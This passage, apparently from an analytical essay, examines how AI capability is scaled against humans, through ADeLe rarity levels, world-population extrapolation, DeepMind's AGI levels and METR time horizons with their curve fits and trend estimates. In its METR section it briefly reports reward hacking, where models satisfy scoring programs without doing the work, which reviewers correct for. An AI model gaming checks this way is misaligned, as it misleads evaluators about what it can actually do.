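Suppose 3 people in 10,000 can answer a question, or about one in 3,300. With B = 10, the question's level is 3.5, because 10^3.5 is about 3,200. With B = 5.1, its level is 5.0, because 5.1^5 is about 3,450. The level is higher with B = 5.1 because each step up the scale divides the share of people who would succeed by 5.1 instead of 10.

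A variant of the formula, L = log_B(√B/p), adds half a level, which would make these values 4.0 and 5.5. This centres each band on a whole number. With B = 10, questions that 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 people can answer score between 2.5 and 3.5, so they round to level 3. The variant also matches ADeLe's more formal rule, under which 95% of random samples of 1,000 people should include someone who can answer a level-3 question. That requires a success rate of about 3 in 1,000, which the variant places at 3.0.

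To find a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other, then estimate the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 4.3 on knowledge of natural sciences, with 62% of about 3,800 questions right. If the test included the hardest questions hundreds of times, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same. Testing other models doesn't change its ability score either. In a blog post about the method, the ADeLe Team contrasts this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose scale shifts as new models and benchmarks are added to the data.

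However, ADeLe's levels come from GPT-4o, which used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and not from human answers. On a sample of 900 ratings, its average agreement with five of the paper's authors, who had first settled their own disagreements, was 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is considered good. This is evidence that the rubrics are clear, but not that one person in 10,000 can answer a level-5 question.

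The ratings help predict models' results. According to the ADeLe Team, a predictor based on the ratings gives a question that GPT-4o solved a higher chance of success than one that it failed about 85% of the time, when both come from tasks the predictor had not seen. But the predictor learns how much each level matters from the model's own results, so it would work equally well if the share of people who would succeed fell threefold from each level to the next instead of tenfold.

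### From tested groups to the whole world

Peter Romero and colleagues try to supply the missing human data in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*. They collected success rates on individual questions from five sources and left out questions that depend on pictures.

| Source | People tested | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA 2009, an international school test | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
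| TIMSS 2003 and 2011, mathematics and science tests | Pupils in grades 4 and 8 | 300 |
| ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests | Several groups, the largest of them international but mostly young | 25 |
| UK Biobank reasoning test | About 168,000 British adults in middle and older age | 13, in two minutes |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of the US and UK | 401 |

None of these groups represents the world, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to adjust the success rates to the world population. Language models are poor at guessing human difficulty unaided, but here they start from a measured rate. One prompt contains a PISA question about the walking speed of a man whose steps are 0.80 metres long. A formula gives him 112 steps a minute, so the answer is about 90 metres a minute, or 5.4 km/h. The prompt describes the pupils, gives their success rate of 19%, and asks what share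 of the world's population would succeed, considering age, schooling, health, forgetting and mental decline. If the model answered 8%, the question's level would rise from 0.7 to 1.1 with B = 10.

Nobody knows the true success rates for the world, so Romero and colleagues tested the method on a smaller extrapolation, from a subgroup to a full sample whose rate they knew. They gave five models the success rate of the subgroup, such as younger people or the pupils of one country, and asked for the rate in the full sample. On ICAR, the models were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 points if the subgroup's rate had been used unchanged. On PISA, they were off by 9 to 11 points.

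On TIMSS, the errors were 12 to 16 points, compared with 13 for the unadjusted rates. Three of the five models did worse than no adjustment, and none ordered the questions as well as the unadjusted rates did. The accuracy of the estimates also depended heavily on the country. Their correlation with the real results was about 0.59 in a group that included the United States, England and Australia, but about 0.02 in one that included Singapore, Korea, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues argue that the method fails predictably, as cultural distance grows. Most people live outside the English-speaking countries, so a scale for the world population needs the method to work there too.

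The models also differ in how far their estimates for the whole world are from the tested groups' success rates. On ICAR, the average difference was 17 points for DeepSeek v3.1 and 34 for Grok 3. On TIMSS, the difference was 9 points for DeepSeek and at least 43 for each of the other four models. Some difference is reasonable, because many adults have forgotten their school science, but the sizes vary too much for all the models to be right.

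Errors of this size matter most when few people can answer a question. If half of all people can answer it, an error of 4 percentage points changes its level by less than 0.04. If one person in 1,000 can answer it, the same error could raise the estimated share from 0.1% to 4.1%, which would lower the level from 3 to 1.4.

### What the fitted bases do to comparisons

Romero and colleagues then used the estimated world rates to check whether each ADeLe level is ten times rarer than the one below. For each kind of demand, they selected the questions on which it was highest, averaged the estimated difficulty at each level and fitted a straight line. For knowledge, difficulty rose by 0.71 powers of ten per level, so each level was 10^0.71, or 5.1, times rarer than the one below.

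| Kind of demand | Fitted base | Share of people who succeed at level 4, from the base alone |
|---|---|---|
| ADeLe's original assumption | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Volume | 32 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Attention | 17 | 1 in 87,000 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 670 |
| Forming new concepts | 3.2 | 1 in 100 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | 1 in 9 |
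| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | 1 in 7 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 1 in 2.5 |

Under the original assumption, a model at level 4 on every scale would be equally far ahead of people on all of them. With the fitted bases, one person in a million would reach that level on volume, but one in seven would reach it on comprehension. A lower level on one scale can also be rarer than a higher level on another, since only one person in 130 would reach level 3 on knowledge. Romero and colleagues find that once the scales share a unit, current models are further ahead of people on knowledge than on other abilities.

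I would not use these bases to compare individual models yet. An ADeLe task at level 5 on volume takes a competent person at least 16 hours. A base of 32 implies that only one person in 33 million could complete it, or about 250 people in the world, yet many ordinary jobs take two working days. The human tests consist mostly of short questions, so the estimated base for volume probably comes from the low levels and doesn't extend to long tasks.

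Guessing may explain some of the low bases, because all the ICAR and UK Biobank questions are multiple choice. With four options, a quarter of people would get even an impossible question right by guessing, so its level could hardly exceed 0.6. ADeLe rates guessability separately, but the formula for L uses the raw success rate.

The fitted lines also start at different heights, which a reader would miss by comparing only the bases. At level 1, success on a spatial question is about 13 times rarer than success on a volume question. For understanding other minds, the line slopes downwards, so questions with higher ratings looked easier. Romero and colleagues attribute this to the small number of questions at levels 3 and 4.

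*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an independent analysis that uses some of the same data, considers the extrapolation to the world population too fragile for now, so it compares models with TIMSS pupils aged 13 to 14. It represents a pupil in the top fifth with a hypothetical pupil who solves every question that at least 20% of pupils solved and fails the rest. Real pupils don't follow this perfect Guttman pattern, but the comparison needs no guesses about the world population. Models reached the hypothetical pupil's level between mid-2023 and mid-2024 wherever the data allowed a comparison. At least one model has since passed level 5 on every group of scales. ADeLe contains no question rated above 5, so scores above that level are also extrapolations.

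### Percentiles in "Levels of AGI"

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris and colleagues, 2023) was an earlier attempt to grade AI against people. It described stages on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) summarises it as a grid, with how well a system performs on one axis and how many kinds of task it can do on the other. Performance runs from Emerging through Competent, Expert and Virtuoso to Superhuman. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) gives the thresholds for Competent, Expert and Virtuoso as the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. The chess computer Deep Blue counted as Virtuoso, but only at chess.

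These percentiles correspond to one skilled adult in 2, 10 and 100, or levels 0.3, 1 and 2 with B = 10. The levels can be much higher when measured against all adults. If one adult in 1,000 has the skill, a system at the 99th percentile of skilled adults outperforms all but about one adult in 100,000, which is level 5.

A percentile also differs from a rarity scale in that it ranks overall performance rather than individual questions. A system that makes no mistakes on a long test of simple sums might beat 99% of people, and so reach the Virtuoso threshold, even though nearly everyone can do each sum.

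DeepMind's 2026 successor, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, replaces the single level with a profile of ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. It compares systems with adults who finished secondary school. This makes a high percentile in specialised subjects much easier to reach than a comparison with skilled adults would, since even a mediocre chemist knows more chemistry than 99% of adults. A score below the sample's median in any faculty counts as a significant weakness. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten would still need further scrutiny, because no practical sample is likely to include the full range of human ability. The published profiles are hypothetical, so the framework doesn't yet rank any real model.

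### Too few people at the rare end

Rarity scales are hardest to check at the levels that matter most for strong models, because random samples contain so few people who can answer the hardest questions. If one person in 100,000 can answer a question, estimating that rate with a standard error of a fifth of its value requires testing about 2.5 million people to find about 25 who succeed.

Testing specialists only partly solves this problem. Suppose one adult in 10,000 has trained in a subject and 70% of those adults can answer a question. Then at least 7 adults in 100,000 can answer it, which puts it at level 4.2 or below. The exact level also depends on how many outsiders can answer it. If one in 10,000 of them can, the total rises to 17 in 100,000 and the level falls to 3.8. A sample of a few hundred outsiders would almost certainly include none of the people who can.

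### Rare knowledge and rare ability

A question can have a low success rate because few people have studied the subject, or because most of those who have still can't answer it. Suppose a language has 800 speakers. Even the four-year-olds among them know its word for "water", but only about one person in 10 million worldwide does, so a question asking for that word is at level 7. A logic puzzle that requires no special knowledge and that one person in 1,000 can solve is only at level 3.

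Let s be the share of people who have learned the necessary material, and q the share of those people who succeed. If nobody else can answer, then p = s × q, and the level is the sum of −log_B(s) and −log_B(q). Two hypothetical questions can therefore have almost the same level for opposite reasons:

| Question | Have learned the material (s) | Succeed if they have (q) | Level due to s | Level due to q | Total |
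|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate chemistry | 1 in 10,000 | 65% | 4.0 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| Contest problem using school mathematics | 1 in 2 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |

The distinction matters for language models because they train on far more text than anyone could read. If two unrelated fields are each known to one person in 1,000, only one person in a million knows both, so a question that requires both is at level 6 instead of 3. But the combination may add little difficulty for a model trained on the literature of both fields. A correct answer is then good evidence that the model has broad knowledge, but only weak evidence that it reasons exceptionally well.

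ADeLe handles much of this by rating knowledge and reasoning separately, but the separation can still fail if a model reaches the answer in a different way. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* gives the example of a question with documents from which a reader can calculate the distance between two remote villages. The question would get high ratings for attention and quantitative reasoning, but a model that already knows the distance needs neither.

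Success among trained people is also an imperfect measure of ability, because people who study graduate chemistry tend to be good at it. If everyone had to take the course, q would probably be lower. Some of the rarity that appears to come from specialisation therefore comes from ability. Teaching the material to a random group before testing them would separate the two better, but would take years for graduate subjects.

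### Choosing the reference population

A question's level, like any success rate, depends on the group of people it refers to, and researchers disagree about which group to use. Some use the world population, skilled adults or people who finished secondary school, while *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the "well-educated adult".

Romero and colleagues compare choosing a reference population to choosing a unit such as the metre or the degree Celsius. They argue that the choice matters little once the scale is fixed, because researchers can then place any group or model on it. The analogy is only partly right, because changing the population can change which of two questions is harder, while changing from metres to feet never changes which of two tables is longer. In India, a question about the rules of cricket is probably easier than one about baseball, but in the United States it is probably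 harder. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that large countries can dominate a world average.

The order seems more stable for reasoning than for school subjects. The average rank correlation between a subgroup's results and the full sample's was 0.89 on ICAR, compared with 0.79 on TIMSS. The list of abilities also depends on culture. In the supplement to the *Nature* version of their paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) accept that every such taxonomy is "culture-laden", partly because they want people to understand it.

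The main argument for using humans as the reference is that the resulting scale is easy to understand. Policymakers and the public have some idea of what people can do, so a human comparison helps them judge which work AI could take over and what risks it poses. The human population also changes more slowly than the population of models, which changes with every new release.

The OECD has built scales for policy use that rate AI capabilities against human ones, with experts judging which level AI has reached. *From PISA to AI* describes the first ratings as informative enough for pilot studies, though they needed updating for the systems of 2025. The ADeLe Team considers its approach more robust because it uses models' results on rated questions, but accepts that the OECD's is simpler and useful to policymakers.

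*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds several tiers of human performance to an existing scale for AI models. People and models have different strengths, and the paper calls a single axis for both "arguably quite objectionable". It therefore also tries four axes, but this loses the single number that made the comparison easy to explain.

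## Measuring a task's difficulty by the time people need

Measuring a task's difficulty by working time takes only a few people who can do the task, whereas finding out whether one person in 100,000 can answer a question takes millions of test-takers. If three skilled programmers each need about four hours to fix a bug, fixing it is a four-hour task, whatever share of the world's population could do it. METR ranks models on this scale by their time horizon. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that METR expects the model to succeed on half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

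A two-hour horizon refers to the person's working time, not the model's. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look up less. Running unattended for two days does not give a model a two-day horizon, because work that a person could have done in an hour counts as a one-hour task however long the model takes.

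### Timing people

METR's tasks come from two collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and from a set of short software tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each task must be self-contained, have a result that a program can check, and be a single piece of work. METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each do one. Debugging a system in which every repair exposes a new fault is a better example of a long task, because nobody can start on the later faults before fixing the earlier ones.

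METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which for n times is the nth root of their product. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person. If a third person gives up after eight hours, the result is still two hours because the attempt failed.

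The people METR times have never seen the project they work on before, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An employee who already knows the code would probably finish sooner. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore may not be able to do what an experienced employee does in two hours.

### From success rates to a time horizon

METR runs each model six times on every task, or roughly 1,000 runs per model. Each run has a limit on time and how much text the model can process. Reviewers then look for reward hacks, in which a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the work, and correct the scores where necessary.

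The next step is to fit a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the two-parameter formula from item response theory, with the logarithm of h as the model's ability, the logarithm of t as the task's difficulty, and β as the discrimination. The main difference is that the difficulties come from people's working times instead of the models' results.

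Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6. Its predicted success rates are:

| Time a skilled person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 60% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 40% |
| 8 hours | 30% |
| 20 hours | 20% |

Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by 2^−0.6, or about two thirds. To find the 80% horizon, set P to 0.8. Then (t/h)^β must equal 1/4, so

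t = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

With these values, t is 120 minutes × 0.099, or about 12 minutes. The same curve gives a 99% horizon of about three seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. A few broken tasks could also ruin the estimate, since one broken task in a hundred would account for all the failures that a 99% success rate allows.

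The 80% horizon is less trustworthy than the 50% one, because the curve has only two parameters and can't fit short and long tasks separately. METR (2026) acknowledges that a model's 80% horizon can fall because the model has improved on long tasks. For example, if better results on long tasks raised h from two hours to three and lowered β from 0.6 to 0.5, the 80% horizon would fall from 12 minutes to 11, even if the model did just as well on short tasks.

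METR thinks a more flexible curve, called a spline, would be better. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used splines and item response theory to recompute the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. Their estimates performed better than METR's in cross-validation, which tests a method on data left out of the fit. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude.

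Even the 50% horizon is an average over tasks that vary widely in difficulty for the model. METR once estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at about another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### More tasks and a faster trend

METR introduced the method in March 2025 with 170 tasks, and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, raised the number of tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because of confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or opportunities for reward hacking. The number of tasks of eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31, but people had been timed on only five of them, and the times for the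 other 26 are estimates.

The new tasks changed the horizons of models that had not themselves changed. GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. With older models lower and newer ones higher, progress looked faster:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

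METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The starting year affects the estimated growth rate even more than the set of tasks does. On the new tasks, the trend since 2023 implies that horizons grow about sevenfold a year, while the trend since 2024 implies about seventeenfold.

The additional long tasks made the estimates more precise. The upper limit of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 21 hours to 12, although METR's best estimate rose slightly, to 5.3 hours.

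### Why estimates above 16 hours became unreliable

To find a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model usually fails. By early 2026 it was running out of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. The set had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

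A made-up case shows why the interval is so wide. Suppose the 20 longest tasks in a set each take people 16 hours, and β is 0.6. If a model solves 12 of them, the curve through that result reaches 50% at 31 hours. If it solves 14, the curve reaches 50% at 66 hours. Two more successes about double the horizon, and both horizons are longer than any task in the set, so they depend on the assumed shape of the curve.

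Small decisions in the analysis also matter more for recent models. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier models (METR, 2026). On May 8, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

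The trend is easier to establish for the past than for the future. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the model's release date, and the slope gives the doubling time. In its March 2025 data, this exponential trend fit much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. A comment on *How to game the METR plot* points out that many curves other than the logistic also give an exponential trend. But *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that four reasonable models of the trend fit the January 2026 data about equally well and give very different forecasts.

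### The November 2026 update

On November 20, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with results on tasks relevant to AI research and development. The rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

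Estimates are hard to avoid for tasks this long. Timing three people on one 40-hour task would take at least 120 hours of skilled work, and more if some of them failed. But if the longest times on the scale are estimates, it loses part of its advantage over FrontierMath, which also depends on experts' judgments of how long a problem would take.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. According to the report, the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. This doubling time, about 110 days, falls between METR's January estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024, so it isn't evidence of a further acceleration.

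This trend would put the best models at roughly a work week. Doubling every 3.6 months from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 gives about 30 hours by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra appeared. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was lower, at 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours.

The models did worse on tasks that require judgment. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers then scored. Newsroom America reports that METR staff considered none of the designs useful, but also that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two statements are hard to reconcile unless a design can pass the bar without being useful to METR's staff. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

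OpenAI found a similar gap in its own data. Its models do less well on real tasks assigned by its employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original set, according to Newsroom America. The work-week figure therefore does not mean that a model can do a week of any employee's work. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks that are hard to check to remain difficult to establish.

### Errors in the human times

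METR's analysis treats each task's human time as if it were known exactly, although some times come from very few people and others are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post of November 29 by a pseudonymous analyst, tests how much this matters. The post recalculates the horizons and the trend with uncertain human times, and also with failed human attempts included:

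| Change to the analysis | Effect on horizons |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals widen by 14% |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons rise by 28–47% |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people | Horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |

The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation.

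Counting failed attempts raises the horizons because it raises the estimated time for each task that someone failed. In the earlier example, two people finished a task in one and four hours and a third gave up after eight. If that person would have needed at least eight hours, the geometric mean is at least 3.2 hours instead of 2, and a model that solves the task gets credit for a longer one. METR drops failures, which therefore makes the models it tests look somewhat weaker. It also times people who don't know the project, which makes the models look stronger than they would in a comparison with experienced employees.

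Applied to a 40-hour horizon, the factor of 2.3 gives a range from 17 to 92 hours, or from two working days to more than two weeks. But an error like this hardly affects the ranking of models. If every human time were half as long as it should be, correcting the times would double every model's horizon and leave their order unchanged. The doubling time would also stay the same, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't change their growth rate. METR's data is therefore better evidence about which model is ahead, and about the pace of progress, than about how many hours of human work a model can do.

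An error that grows with task length would change the estimated doubling time. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are relative to short ones. Suppose the one-minute tasks have the right times, but the people who did them would need 32 hours for a task listed as 16 hours, with the error growing steadily in between. Progress from one minute to the top of that range would then be 10.9 doublings instead of 9.9 over the same period, so the true doubling time would be about 9% shorter. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the necessary data.

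## Where the time a task takes and its difficulty come apart

Even if METR's human times are all accurate, they could be a poor guide to how hard its tasks are. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an interview with a METR researcher recorded in September 2025, Daniel Filan compares multiplying 67 by 34 on paper with solving a simple differential equation. Either takes a couple of minutes for someone who knows how, but far fewer people know how to solve the equation.

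Adding two long tasks gives all four combinations of time and rarity (the figures are rough guesses):

| Task | Time for someone who can do it | Adults who can do it | Rank by time | Rank by rarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply 67 by 34 on paper | 2 minutes | 1 in 2 | Low | Low |
| Solve a simple differential equation | 2 minutes | 1 in 200 | Low | High |
| Read a 500-page novel and summarise its plot | 15 hours | 1 in 2 | High | Low |
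| Solve a research problem in mathematics | 15 hours | 1 in 100,000 | High | High |

Time and rarity rank the equation and the novel differently. Suppose one model can solve the equation but loses track of the novel's plot, while another can summarise the novel but not solve the equation. The second model ranks higher by time, because the novel takes 450 times as long, but the first ranks higher by rarity, because 100 times fewer people can solve the equation than can summarise the novel. Thorndike and colleagues drew a similar distinction when they separated level from speed.

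### Times from people who succeeded

METR uses only the times of successful attempts. Suppose ten skilled programmers try each of two tasks. All ten finish the first in about two hours, but only one finishes the second, also in two hours. METR's method would count both as two-hour tasks, so a model would get the same credit for either.

Such failures are common in METR's data. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, examined the original 2025 results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He notes that people succeeded only about half the time on tasks of around 1.5 hours, and a little over a fifth of the time on tasks of around 12 hours.

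David Rein, the METR researcher in the AXRP interview, defends leaving failures out. A success shows that someone can do the task in that time, but people may fail because METR misjudged their expertise, the software broke, they got bored, or they quit early to move on to another task with a bonus for success. Rein agrees that failure by a qualified person is some evidence of difficulty, but thinks METR would need more attempts at each task to use it.

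Time probably becomes a worse measure of difficulty as tasks get longer. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem after about seven years of work, but other mathematicians had failed to prove it for more than three centuries. Calling it a seven-year task greatly understates how hard it was.

One simple correction is to divide the time by the success rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) does this for OSWorld, a test of operating a computer through its screen. People succeeded on only 72% of the tasks, so the correction lengthens them by 38%. The second programming task above would become a 20-hour task, which is the average total work needed for one success if every failed attempt also takes two hours.

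### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

On METR's tasks, human time is a good overall guide to how hard a task is for models. *BRIDGE* (2026) uses item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from models' results. A straight line relating that difficulty to the logarithm of human time explains 81% of the variation. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, times predicted from models' results explain only 45% of the variation in how long people took. METR's tasks range from seconds to many hours, which makes a relationship look strong even if it does not hold over part of the range.

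When METR fits its curve, it assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. In an October 2026 re-analysis, Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a spline shared by all the models. They found that difficulty for the models is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

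If a model solves half of the 3-minute tasks, and 30-minute tasks are hardly any harder, it solves nearly half of those too. A slight improvement could then move its horizon from 3 minutes to 30, which would look like more than three doublings on a chart of time horizons.

Most of the spline's gain in accuracy over METR's curve came from GPT-4-era models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two curves are nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that there could be another flat or steep stretch among longer tasks, which checks based on METR's curve would not detect.

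Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability on a scale that doesn't use units of time. After rescaling, these ability scores match METR's published horizons for leading models almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons do. METR's horizons may therefore be better as ability scores than as literal task lengths.

### Contest problems and long videos

In its July 2025 study, METR applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. It measured how much a model's odds of failure rise when the time a person needs for a task doubles. On METR's own tasks, the odds rise by a factor of about 1.8. If the factor was below 1.28 for more than half the models, METR considered time too weak a predictor to give a meaningful horizon.

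The time a task takes predicted failure well on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, and on practice versions of the AIME, an American mathematics contest. It hardly predicted failure on questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its accuracy would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes.

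Most of a long video may be irrelevant to the question, so METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which records how much footage each question depends on. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points each time the relevant footage doubled, and even that drop could be due to chance. METR suspects that a question about an hour of video doesn't take many more steps to answer than one about a minute of video.

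However, these results concern the length of the video, and a person can skip most of it. They show that the amount of material is a poor measure of working time, but they are weaker evidence that working time fails to predict difficulty.

The mathematics result has a different weakness, which is that nobody timed people on the practice AIME questions. A METR researcher assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, then divided the times by estimated success rates, which fall from 98% on the first question to 10% on the last. If the last question is also the longest and the first is the shortest, the last counts as 49 times as long as the first. The difference in success rates contributes more to that figure than the difference in time, so it's unsurprising that the adjusted times predict failure.

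The relationship can also weaken as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, the time humans spent on a question seemed to predict GPT-4 Turbo's failures but was only weakly related to the failures of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, though the sample was small.

Even where the time a task takes predicts failure within a field, equally long tasks in different fields can differ greatly in how hard they are for models. METR found that the best models of early 2025 had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, contest mathematics and programming, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter in operating a computer visually.

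### Toby Ord's half-life hypothesis

Ord proposed a simple explanation for why models fail more often on longer tasks. If a task is a chain of steps and one mistake ruins the whole task, a longer chain has more opportunities for failure. Suppose the chance of failing is the same for every minute of human time. Success then declines in the same way as a radioactive element decays:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h),

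where t is the human time for the task and h is the model's 50% horizon, which is now also its half-life. A model with a half-life of two hours succeeds on a half of two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and an eighth of six-hour tasks. This would explain why a model that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday and Tuesday.

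The hypothesis also predicts the 80% horizon. Setting P to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 times the 50% horizon.

Measured ratios are lower than a constant risk would predict. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the prediction given the noise in the data. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, or ratios of 0.17 to 0.25. By March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at just over one hour. A constant risk would predict an 80% horizon of nearly four hours.

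The exact ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon depends heavily on a few failures at easy tasks. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon rose to over two hours, so the ratio more than doubled.

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that allows the risk of failure to change during a task:

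P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

The risk is constant if k is 1, as in Ord's hypothesis, and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, with the leading models between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for people. Ord abandoned the hypothesis because of these estimates, and concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that the risk systematically declines during a task.

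The table compares these curves for a model with a two-hour horizon. METR's curve here has the average slope in the original data, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

| Human time for the task | Constant risk | Falling risk (k = 0.6) | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 93% | 84% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 63% | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
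| 4 hours | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 20% | 23% |
| 20 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 12% |

Hamilton found that the falling-risk curve fit seven models better and METR's curve fit seven others better. The two curves give similar predictions in the middle, but Ord notes that one gives a 99% horizon 20 times shorter than the other. The choice of curve matters less for ranking models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which tests models on mathematical programming puzzles, gets similar rankings from constant risk and from METR's curve.

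### Accumulated risk or harder tasks

A curve that looks like falling risk doesn't prove that a model becomes less likely to fail as it works, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose the risk of failure is constant within each task, but half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The model succeeds on 45% of two-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant risk, it would then succeed on 20% of four-hour tasks. It actually succeeds on 36%, and almost all of those successes are on easy tasks.

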